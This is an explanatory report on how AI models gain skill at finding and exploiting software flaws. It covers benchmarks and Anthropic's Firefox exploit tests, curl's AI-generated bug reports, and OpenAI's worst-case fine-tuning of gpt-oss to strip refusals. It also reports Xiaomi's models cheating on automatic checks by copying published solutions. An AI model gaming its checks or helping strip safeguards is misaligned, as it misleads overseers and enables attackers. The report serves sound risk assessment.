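Heelan adds that the agent should be able to search offline. It can fail thousands of times against its own copy of QuickJS without a victim noticing. He says this pattern doesn't extend to using an exploit to get into a network, moving between machines, keeping access or stealing data. For those tasks, the agent has to do some of its searching in the victim's network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. He says his experiment provides less information about them.

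A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure has probability d of ending the operation. With unlimited attempts, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

Offline, a failed attempt can't end the operation, so an attacker can keep trying until one works. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If each failure instead has a 20% chance of ending the operation, the chance of ever succeeding is only 21%, however many tokens the attacker can buy. To raise it, the attacker would need an agent that succeeds more often or gets caught less.

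Heelan doesn't think these tasks are beyond AI, and suggests watching site reliability engineering, a legitimate job with the same difficulty. These engineers keep companies' live systems running, and one careless action, such as deleting a database, can do permanent damage. If companies start selling agents that fully automate this work, he argues, similar agents could probably operate inside a victim's network. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had managed it.

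### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it

Attackers need to find a flaw before they can exploit it, and the two tasks are checked differently. The usual evidence for a flaw is an input that crashes the program, which a machine can confirm by running the input again. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a report from Anthropic, that a crash doesn't show that an attacker could do any harm. A successful exploit is evidence of harm because the checker tests for the harmful result itself.

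Even that check doesn't show which flaw an exploit used. On ExploitGym, a test built from 898 known flaws, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 broke into 36 targets but used the intended flaw in only 15, and the testers needed a second model to judge which flaw it had used. An attacker wouldn't care, but a developer using the test for training might, because of the problem Brumley described with models that keep returning to the same easy flaw. Testers may also simplify a target to make checking easier. In one evaluation, Anthropic ran Firefox's JavaScript engine as a separate program instead of the full browser to keep the checks simple and reliable.

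Automatic search for crashes is older than language models. In fuzzing, a program feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, gives some idea of how much this older method can find. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per successful task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

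Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software. It found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model, so blind search with a reliable checker was enough for more than half of them. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues judged that this was mostly because language models could read the code and work out what kind of input would reach the flaw. However, the fuzzer had ideal conditions, because the researchers pointed it only at parts of the software that they knew to be vulnerable. The organisers had also made some flaws easy to find because they wanted to test repairs.

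Repairs were harder to check than exploits. A program can confirm that a patched version still builds, no longer crashes on the known input and passes the project's tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them, then had two people review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed the software's behaviour in ways that the tests didn't cover. The language-model computation for the two agents cost about $341, while the human review took two person-weeks.

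This gives attackers an advantage in checking, because a program can confirm that an exploit works but a person may have to confirm that a patch does. If Wei is right, skill at patching should grow more slowly than skill at exploitation. The competition didn't test this directly, because it didn't require full exploits. Between the semifinal in August 2024 and the final a year later, the share of planted flaws that teams found rose from 37% to 86%, and the share they patched rose from 25% to 68%. Proportionally, patching improved at least as fast as finding. The comparison is rough, because teams in the semifinal could submit patches only for flaws their own systems had found, and the final dropped that rule.

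### Whether a report matters

Software maintainers have to decide which reports deserve attention. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer tool used in many devices and programs. In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours under its bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws. ITPro reports that curl had received 20 since the start of the year, and that none described a vulnerability, although some described genuine bugs.

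Stenberg ended the bounty that month. According to LWN, he had already tried asking people to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them publicly. People soon stopped admitting to AI use, and anyone he banned could open a new account. He blames people more than AI, because they can submit a report with little effort and hope for a reward. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also describes how little effort it takes to ask a model to find a "problem" and how much time and effort it takes to deal with a plausible false report.

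The quality of the reports soon improved. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the change to around March and calls the new situation "high quality chaos". By May, he wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), researchers were using AI effectively and sending curl many good reports. But AI tools still made mistakes about which faults were security problems. Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that a scan of curl with Mythos Preview listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, of which three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

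A larger batch arrived in November 2026, when an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Each came with a reproducer, a way to make the fault happen again. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, gives the maintainers' first verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

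Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real fault, but only five of those faults mattered for security. One report was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have created the weakness the report described. The maintainers had recently tightened their criteria for what counts as a vulnerability, so they might have accepted more of the reports a year earlier. Still, a reproducer can't show whether a fault would help an attacker. To judge that, people had to consider how others use curl and what an attacker could realistically control.

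### Firefox fixes rise from 20–30 a month to 423

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. This table shows where Mozilla says the April fixes came from. Mozilla gives only rough thirds for the last three groups.

| Source of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
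| Outside reports | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |

Mozilla's own AI system accounted for about four fifths of the fixes. Earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code, had failed because they produced too many false positives. In the new system, a model also writes and runs test cases, and the system discards suspected bugs that it can't reproduce.

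Mozilla credits more capable models as well as better methods, so this is weaker evidence for the value of a checker than it first appears. Mozilla built the system with Opus 4.6, which already found many unknown flaws, and later switched to Mythos Preview. Both the model and the method changed within a few months, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without comparing the old and new models on the same code. The work also needed people, more than 100 of whom contributed code.

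The monthly count also doesn't measure how fast AI's skill grew. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, so the first thorough search drew on a large backlog that may not be there for later searches. Mozilla also didn't show that attackers could use all of these bugs. It rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, mainly from the type of crash, and generally doesn't build exploits to confirm that a bug can be used in an attack. Most such bugs wouldn't compromise Firefox on their own, because the browser has several layers of defence. Treating any of these crashes as potentially dangerous lets Mozilla avoid much of the slow judgement that curl's maintainers had to make, but it also means fixing bugs that might never have helped an attacker.

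### How much retrying explains

Heelan got his exploits without training a model, so an attacker with access to a capable model may not need to train one either. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained the models he used, and his results don't show how much of that training involved hacking. One way to separate the effect of retrying from the effect of the model's skill is to keep the checker fixed and change the model.

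Models differ widely in their ability to write exploits, even when they have a checker and a chance to retry. ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon test that scores attacks by stage, uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model gets the same tools and a limit of 300 turns, and a program scores the results. Cheng and colleagues report that all the models could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards an exploit, and only Mythos Preview took full control of the engine with these shared tools. *ExploitGym* also found large differences. With two hours allowed per flaw, GPT-5.5 produced 120 working exploits, eight times as many as Opus 4.6, although each model used its own developer's tools.

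More attempts might narrow the gap. On ExploitBench, each model had six attempts per flaw, or 246 in total. A model that never took full control could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 60 attempts per flaw would exploit about half of the flaws. Anthropic gave Claude about 350 attempts at a single Firefox flaw, and it produced an exploit. With that many attempts, even a 1% chance of success on each would probably have been enough. These estimates hold only if the chance is the same for every flaw and every attempt. If a model can't think of a step that the exploit requires, more attempts will mostly fail in the same way.

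Training with a checker can raise a model's success rate. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user account, a task that a program can check. Within 20 rounds of interaction, the untrained model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Its success rate rose to 79.2% after it learned from another model's successful attempts, then to 93.3% after reinforcement learning with the checker. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run without this extra training.

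## Claude Mythos Preview and hacking skill gained from general coding training

A model may become good at hacking through training on other tasks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for the hacking skills it showed. The paper attributes those skills to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which it says also made the model better at repairing flaws.

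If practice at programming also teaches hacking, a checker for programming tasks would be enough to train hacking skill, and the forecast would depend less on whether a program can check that a break-in succeeded.

### From two Firefox exploits to 181

Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and Anthropic asked it to write exploits for them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic called the exploits "crude" because they worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections.

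Anthropic then turned this work into a fixed test, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found and makes five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. It must identify the useful crashes and build an exploit from one of them. It gets a full mark for copying a secret that JavaScript code can't normally reach, and half a mark for partial control of the program. The engine runs without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from a break-in, so an exploit that gets a full mark might still fail against an ordinary user's browser.

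Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts, so it scored at least half a mark in 84% of attempts. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the system card's charts, gives the figure for Opus 4.6 as 15.2%.

Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two unusually useful bugs, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed both bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72% to 4.4%. Its rate of at least partial control stayed almost the same, at 85.2%, while Opus 4.6's rate of at least partial control fell to 7.6%. Mythos Preview could therefore usually gain some control of the engine without the two bugs, but it reliably produced full exploits only when they were available.

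Anthropic also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached level one in 150 to 175 cases, level two in about 100 and level three once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the first two levels and ten at level five, where an attacker controls what the program does next. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83. The models differed much more in exploiting flaws than in locating them, partly because Opus 4.6 was already good at locating them.

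### How coding practice could produce hacking skill

Programming and hacking share many component skills. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw came from two programming errors that caused a crash only in combination. To find it, the model had to follow how the code kept track of incoming data and notice a case that looked impossible. Programmers do much the same when they debug a mysterious crash. Carlini and colleagues also describe writing exploits as a mostly mechanical process of combining well-understood techniques, which is how programmers build a lot of ordinary software.

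Steady gains in these shared skills could produce a sudden jump in exploits. An exploit takes several steps, so a little more reliability at each step makes finishing much more likely, as on AISI's ranges. Cheng and colleagues say they were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

General training could also raise a model's success rate on exploits enough for it to learn from a checker, which requires groups of attempts in which some succeed and others fail. On the Firefox test, Anthropic measured a full-exploit rate of 1.2% for Opus 4.7 and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 18% of groups of 16 attempts would have mixed results with Opus 4.7, and about 77% with Opus 4.8. The real shares would be lower because some crashes are much harder to exploit than others.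 Still, Opus 4.8 could have learned a lot from a checker that was of little use for training Opus 4.7.

These explanations can both be true. If a model needs practice on hacking tasks to become dangerous, a developer can limit its hacking skill by leaving those tasks out of training, but this achieves much less if the skills that hacking shares with general coding are enough.

### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

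Outsiders can't check Anthropic's statement about its own model without seeing the training tasks. The system card says the training data came from public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and that "substantial" post-training followed, but it doesn't list the programming tasks. Anthropic also says Mythos Preview's general abilities rose faster than its earlier trend, and credits research advances by its staff. It kept the details confidential, although it told some outside reviewers more.

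Mythos Preview could have trained on security work even if nobody set out to teach it hacking. Collections of programming tasks can include repairs to security flaws, and a model that practises these repairs learns what a dangerous error looks like. Public web pages also contain detailed accounts of past attacks. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in the Linux kernel, the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. It may therefore have learned part of its skill from reading about hacking, and programming practice may have taught it to apply that knowledge. The previously unreported flaws it found are better evidence of new ability, because it can't have memorised them.

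Anthropic has an interest in the answer too, because a company that had deliberately trained a model to write exploits would have to explain why. But Anthropic's account isn't implausible, and AISI also came to see hacking skill largely as a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

Other developers, such as Xiaomi, do train models directly on security tasks. This shows that at least one developer expected gains beyond those from general programming practice, but it doesn't show how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

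### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 improve without hacking tasks

Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that it "intentionally avoided" training two later models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks. This is a stronger claim than the one about Mythos Preview, so these two models are a better test of whether hacking skill transfers from general coding training.

Both improved at hacking anyway. The table shows their results on the Firefox test with safeguards off, taken from the Opus 4.8 system card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The Mythos Preview figures come from a repeat of the test and differ slightly from the originals. The last column divides the rate of full exploits by the rate of at least partial control.

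| Model | At least partial control | Full exploit | Share of partial successes that became full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

Opus 5 wrote full exploits six times as often as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says it trained neither model on hacking. Opus 5 also did better on ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where it produced 99 complete exploits and Opus 4.8 produced two. On a smaller and harder version of Anthropic's open-source test, Opus 5 found at least a crash in 79.4% of targets, up from 38.5% for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, a model can learn to write exploits without practising on hacking tasks.

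Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small number of partners, was still ahead of Opus 5. It crashed about as many of the open-source targets but took full control of 13, compared with four for Opus 5. It also produced 132 complete exploits on ExploitBench. But AISI found the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

The difference in exploit writing between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is hard to explain by programming skill alone. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat every other model, including Fable 5, on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so if exploit writing followed scores on programming tests, Opus 5 should have been close to Mythos 5 at writing exploits. The comparison is imperfect, because the older Opus 4.8 took over whenever a safety filter stopped Opus 5 or Fable 5 during the test.

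If Mythos 5 was trained on hacking tasks, that could explain the gap. So could abilities that programming tests don't measure, since Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit known flaws within a time limit. The AI commentator thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5 may be better at making progress over a long attempt, and either explanation could account for that. A gap remained in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests.

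A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on programming tasks with all security work removed, train a second on the same tasks plus hacking exercises, and leave a third unchanged. Any hacking skill the first copy gained over the third would be transfer from programming, and the second copy's lead over the first would show how much direct practice added. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is less clean because the company may also have changed the model's size, data and training methods. Its results show that hacking skill can rise when a developer leaves out hacking tasks, but not how much of the rise came from programming practice.

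### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skill, which means trying to weaken that skill while preserving others. The launch announcement doesn't describe the method or include a measurement of its effect.

Programming skill kept improving. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, nearly 10% above Opus 4.6. But thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes the two models as similar in hacking skill. These results could mean that Anthropic partly separated the two skills.

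The Firefox results make that less convincing. Opus 4.7 gained at least partial control in 35.2% of attempts, more than twice the 15.2% for Opus 4.6. These figures come from separate runs of the test, but Mythos Preview's rate changed by less than three percentage points between runs. So Anthropic's effort to hold back Opus 4.7's hacking skills did not stop this one from improving. It may have slowed the improvement, but nobody can tell without a version of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without that effort.

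Hacking skill would be difficult to reduce selectively because it overlaps with ordinary coding skill. A model has to recognise a dangerous memory error to repair it, and companies want models that write secure code. Training might still weaken a model's ability at the later stages of exploit writing, which ordinary programmers rarely need. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is largest at those stages, though no one has shown that leaving out hacking tasks caused it.

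Blocking requests had a clearer effect in Anthropic's own tests. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both scored zero on the Firefox test. The models still had the skill, however, and a user who got around the safeguards could use it. Anthropic has not been able to rely on training choices instead. The later Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model it launched with hacking safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1.

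### Skills that lie close to a checkable one

If transfer explains most of the growth in hacking, Wei's five conditions leave out an important factor, which is whether a skill draws on the same abilities as one that programs can check. A dangerous skill that does could grow quickly even if nobody can check it automatically. For example, finding a valuable file in a stolen archive is hard to score, but it uses reading and search skills that developers can train in other ways.

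We need a way to measure how close two skills are, or anyone could call them close after seeing them improve together. A developer could train a model on one task and record how much it improves at another. Comparing Opus models is a rough substitute for that experiment. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rate of full Firefox exploits rose from 8.8% to 52.4%. The success rate rose only from 24.4% to 33.7% on nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks on networks with monitoring that responds to intruders. Perhaps general training helps more with writing exploits than with running a whole attack because writing exploits is more like programming. Nine challenges are too few to settle that, and the same gain in skill could raise scores on two tests by different amounts.

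Gains in biology are harder to attribute to general training. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on all of Anthropic's life-science tests. It gained 10.2 percentage points on organic chemistry tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements, and 7.7 points on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Anthropic says it kept hacking tasks out of the model's training but makes no such claim about biology, so direct training could explain these gains. The tasks' answers can also be checked against known results, and none of the tasks requires lab work.

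The assessment of Mythos Preview gives some reason to doubt that transfer into biology is as strong as transfer into hacking. The model's general improvement brought a leap in hacking skill, but Anthropic judged its risk profile for known chemical and biological weapons to be effectively similar to that of earlier models. Because overall risk also depends on safeguards and on what people can do in a laboratory, the model could have learned a good deal of biology without changing that judgement.

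For persuasion, Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by itself, and a version without safeguards remained well below the level needed. But this test measures planning and carrying out an operation, and a model could fail it while still writing messages that change people's minds. To detect transfer into persuasion, researchers would need to measure how persuasive successive models are, using models that no developer had trained on people's responses, and check whether persuasiveness rose with programming and reasoning scores.

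## Open-weight models that outsiders train with their own automatic checks

Anthropic could leave hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training because it alone controls the model's parameters. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further on their own tasks, and if a program can check the attempts, they don't have to pay experts to mark them. An outsider could add a skill that the developer left out or tried to weaken.

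An outsider who trains an open-weight model starts with the most expensive work already done. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the main training of the larger gpt-oss model took the equivalent of 2.1 million hours on one high-end AI chip. OpenAI released both models in August 2025 for anyone to download. Before the release, it tried to find out how much more dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the larger one.

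### OpenAI trains its own model for misuse

Developers of open models had usually tested how often a model refuses dangerous requests, which gives little idea of what it can do once someone has trained the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 117 billion parameters, for misuse and measured what it could then do.

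Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version worked through written questions and exercises while searching the web. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and they kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

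The imagined attacker has technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, so few real attackers would be as well equipped as they were. They also note that putting together some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

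They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before the extra training | Almost always, on long questions about biological threats | Never, on the hacking tests |
| Change after training | Substantial gains on many tests | Slight gain on professional challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests, behind on the rest | Three points behind on professional challenges |
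| Hardest test | Below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No simulated network completed without hints |

The flag in a hacking challenge is close to an ideal checker, so on Wei's account the hacking version should have gained at least as much as the biology version, but it gained much less.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and using the web better. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. A rise like that mostly reflects knowledge the model already had. The hacking version had no refusals to remove, and the web helped it little. It didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information by browsing in only 4%.

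The hacking version also failed mostly for reasons unrelated to hacking. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, used hints poorly and gave up too early on promising approaches. These faults remained even though OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work on its own, and training on another 264 challenges did little to fix them.

The biology tests had automatic checks too, since a program or a second model marked the answers against a key or a list of criteria. The experiment compared two kinds of exercise that a computer can score, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to train a model with results from a real laboratory. Automatic checks didn't guarantee success even on written exercises. Early trials had shown that gpt-oss was weakest at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so Wallace and colleagues added exercises for that skill. The trained model still scored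 below the median expert's 42% on one test of that skill.

### Retrying without a good checker

Wallace and colleagues also tried to improve the finished models by giving them more attempts. For hacking, they estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^a),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and a allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If a is 1, the attempts are independent. If a were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones, because 19 is roughly the square root of 367.

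Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of some open-source software, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unseen on a live system. Heelan made the same distinction between offline and online search.

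In biology, several copies of the model answered each multiple-choice question, and the most common answer was used. Adding more copies didn't improve the score. A vote can only return the answer the model already tends to give, whereas a hacker's automatic checker can pick out one success from hundreds of failures. Retrying therefore helps someone much less if they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

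### METR's review and the limits of OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI concluded that neither version reached "High", a threshold of dangerous capability at which it has said stronger safeguards apply. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's conclusion contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine by its own count. One recommendation concerned the test of errors in laboratory procedures, because an earlier version had overstated the models' scores. OpenAI corrected the test and reran every model.

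METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't say what they were. Readers can therefore compare gpt-oss's scores with those of experts and other models, but can't check how OpenAI reached its verdict from those scores.

The review also left out anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the new version. An attacker could download that version without paying for the training.

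OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be much more dangerous than the open models people could already download. Partway through the work, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released, and OpenAI found these open models competitive with the specially trained gpt-oss on biology tests. Neither had received such training, which would probably have raised their scores. This made the release of gpt-oss look less important. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level.

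The hacking result is probably the most outdated. The training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Without hints, the model had a 0% success rate on the simulated networks, so those networks couldn't have served as training tasks that reward only complete success. Repeating the experiment with a stronger open model would give the checker more successes to reinforce from the start.

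### A small model trained for about $121

Extra training helped much more in an experiment by Normann and colleagues at TU Wien in Vienna. A model with four billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of gpt-oss, learned to take over a Linux computer from an ordinary user account.

The task was much narrower than OpenAI's. The test had 12 scenarios with ten runs each, and ten of the scenarios were variations on types of problem the model had practised. OpenAI's challenges ranged from cryptography to flaws in websites. The small model also had more to learn from a stronger one. About three quarters of its improvement came from imitating successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues also tried imitation, using attempts by a precursor of o3, but it didn't improve gpt-oss.

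The training cost an estimated $121 in computing. Reinforcement learning took about 11.5 hours on four high-end chips, or 46 chip-hours, compared with 2.1 million chip-hours for the main training of gpt-oss. The estimate covers only the version that Normann and colleagues finally chose, not their own time or the other versions they trained to find a design that worked.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
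|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 40.8% | 0.4 cents |
| Small model after imitation | 79.2% | 0.3 cents |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 0.2 cents |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 80.8% | 1.2 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 99.2% | 0.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 100% | 17.6 cents |

Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 83 times as much per success as the trained model, so the training would pay for itself after roughly 700 successes. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a more useful comparison. It had no special training on the task, but it did better than the small model it had taught. It cost only about a quarter of a cent more per success, so the training would pay for itself only after about 47,000 successes.

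An attacker who can run V4 Flash therefore gains little from training a small model. The small model's main advantage is that its 8 GB of files fit on a single consumer graphics card, while those of V4 Flash take up about 160 GB. Normann and colleagues present this as a benefit for defenders, who may not be allowed to send information about their systems to an outside company, but an attacker could value the same privacy.

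The test covers only one part of an attack, because the model starts with an account on the machine. Every machine in the test also has a weakness to exploit, so the results don't show whether the model would give up on a secure machine or report a weakness that isn't there.

### Failures on the one family left out of training

Normann and colleagues deliberately left container escapes out of the training. A container is software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The trained model succeeded in two of ten runs on the one scenario that required a container escape, and in all 110 runs on the other 11 scenarios.

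The small model identified the weakness in every failed run and usually got partway through the attack. Gemma 4 31B, which is nearly eight times larger and had no special training, succeeded in all ten runs. Normann and colleagues suspect the small model had too little knowledge of this kind of software for reinforcement learning to build on.

Ten runs on a single family are weak evidence about transfer in general. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. Even 51% is far below the model's results on familiar families, so the average of 93.3% would be a poor guide to how well it would do against a new kind of weakness.

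Training could also go on too long. After the first few hundred of 1,000 training steps, the model's success rate on new scenarios began to fall, while its success rate on the training scenarios stayed high. When Normann and colleagues also rewarded the model for finishing in fewer rounds, the fall was steeper, from 90% to 75%. The model seems to have learned to try familiar attacks before looking for signs that they would work. The checker's scores during training did not show the decline, so an outsider would need a second set of varied problems that the model never trains on to detect it.

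### Xiaomi's $2.6 million training run

A large company can afford to train a model on many kinds of tasks. *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's October 2026 report, describes reinforcement learning on coding, general office work, visual design and security in a single run. The run cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models, which has about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for the smaller.

Security made up 4% of the tasks. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so roughly 1,000 of them would have been on security. If each attempt cost the same, security's share of the larger model's bill would be about $100,000. This estimate is rough because some tasks take much longer than others.

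For the security tasks, Xiaomi had the models reproduce known flaws in real software, partly because tens of thousands of confirmed examples already exist. OpenAI trained its hacking version on 264 challenges. Wei's five conditions describe how easily someone can check a solution, but not how many different problems are available for practice. The TU Wien results suggest that this variety matters a great deal, because a model trained with a good checker but too few kinds of problem learns only a narrow skill.

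Xiaomi reports that performance on its own security test rose during the run, as did performance in the other areas. The larger model's score on a coding test rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Coding made up 68% of the training tasks, and Anthropic's results with Opus 5 suggest that hacking skill can rise without hacking practice. The security tasks may therefore account for only part of the security gain. A second run without those tasks would show how much they contributed.

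Xiaomi also had to keep models from cheating on its automatic checks. In coding tasks, models searched for published solutions instead of working out their own. Xiaomi had a separate AI agent look for ways to cheat in the training environments, and it kept finding ones that staff had not seen before. Xiaomi fixed the environments and repeated the search until the agent found nothing. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts. Grading took 12.7% of the larger model's computing bill, or about $330,000. Each automatic check costs little, but building reliable checks for a broad range of tasks takes a lot of work.

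Outsiders can reuse some of that work. Xiaomi published a nine-billion-parameter model, its training software, and a collection of tasks with checkers in several areas so that other researchers can reproduce and extend its results. The software also reduces the engineering work for anyone who wants to use their own tasks.

### Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking

An outsider may gain more by waiting for the next open model than by training the current one. In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking. It tested two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 of its short tasks and several simulated networks.

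GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

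If the frontier time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. With the earlier lag of six to ten months, the ratio would have been 2.4 to 4.4.

That calculation probably understates the gap in June 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came out in April, were above the trend, and GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make a similar jump.

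DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind closed models on long attacks than on short tasks. It matched a five-month-old closed model on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the best hacking model even when it was new. AISI couldn't tell whether the open models stalled there because they lacked a hacking skill or because they struggled to keep a long plan going, a problem Wallace and colleagues had seen in gpt-oss.

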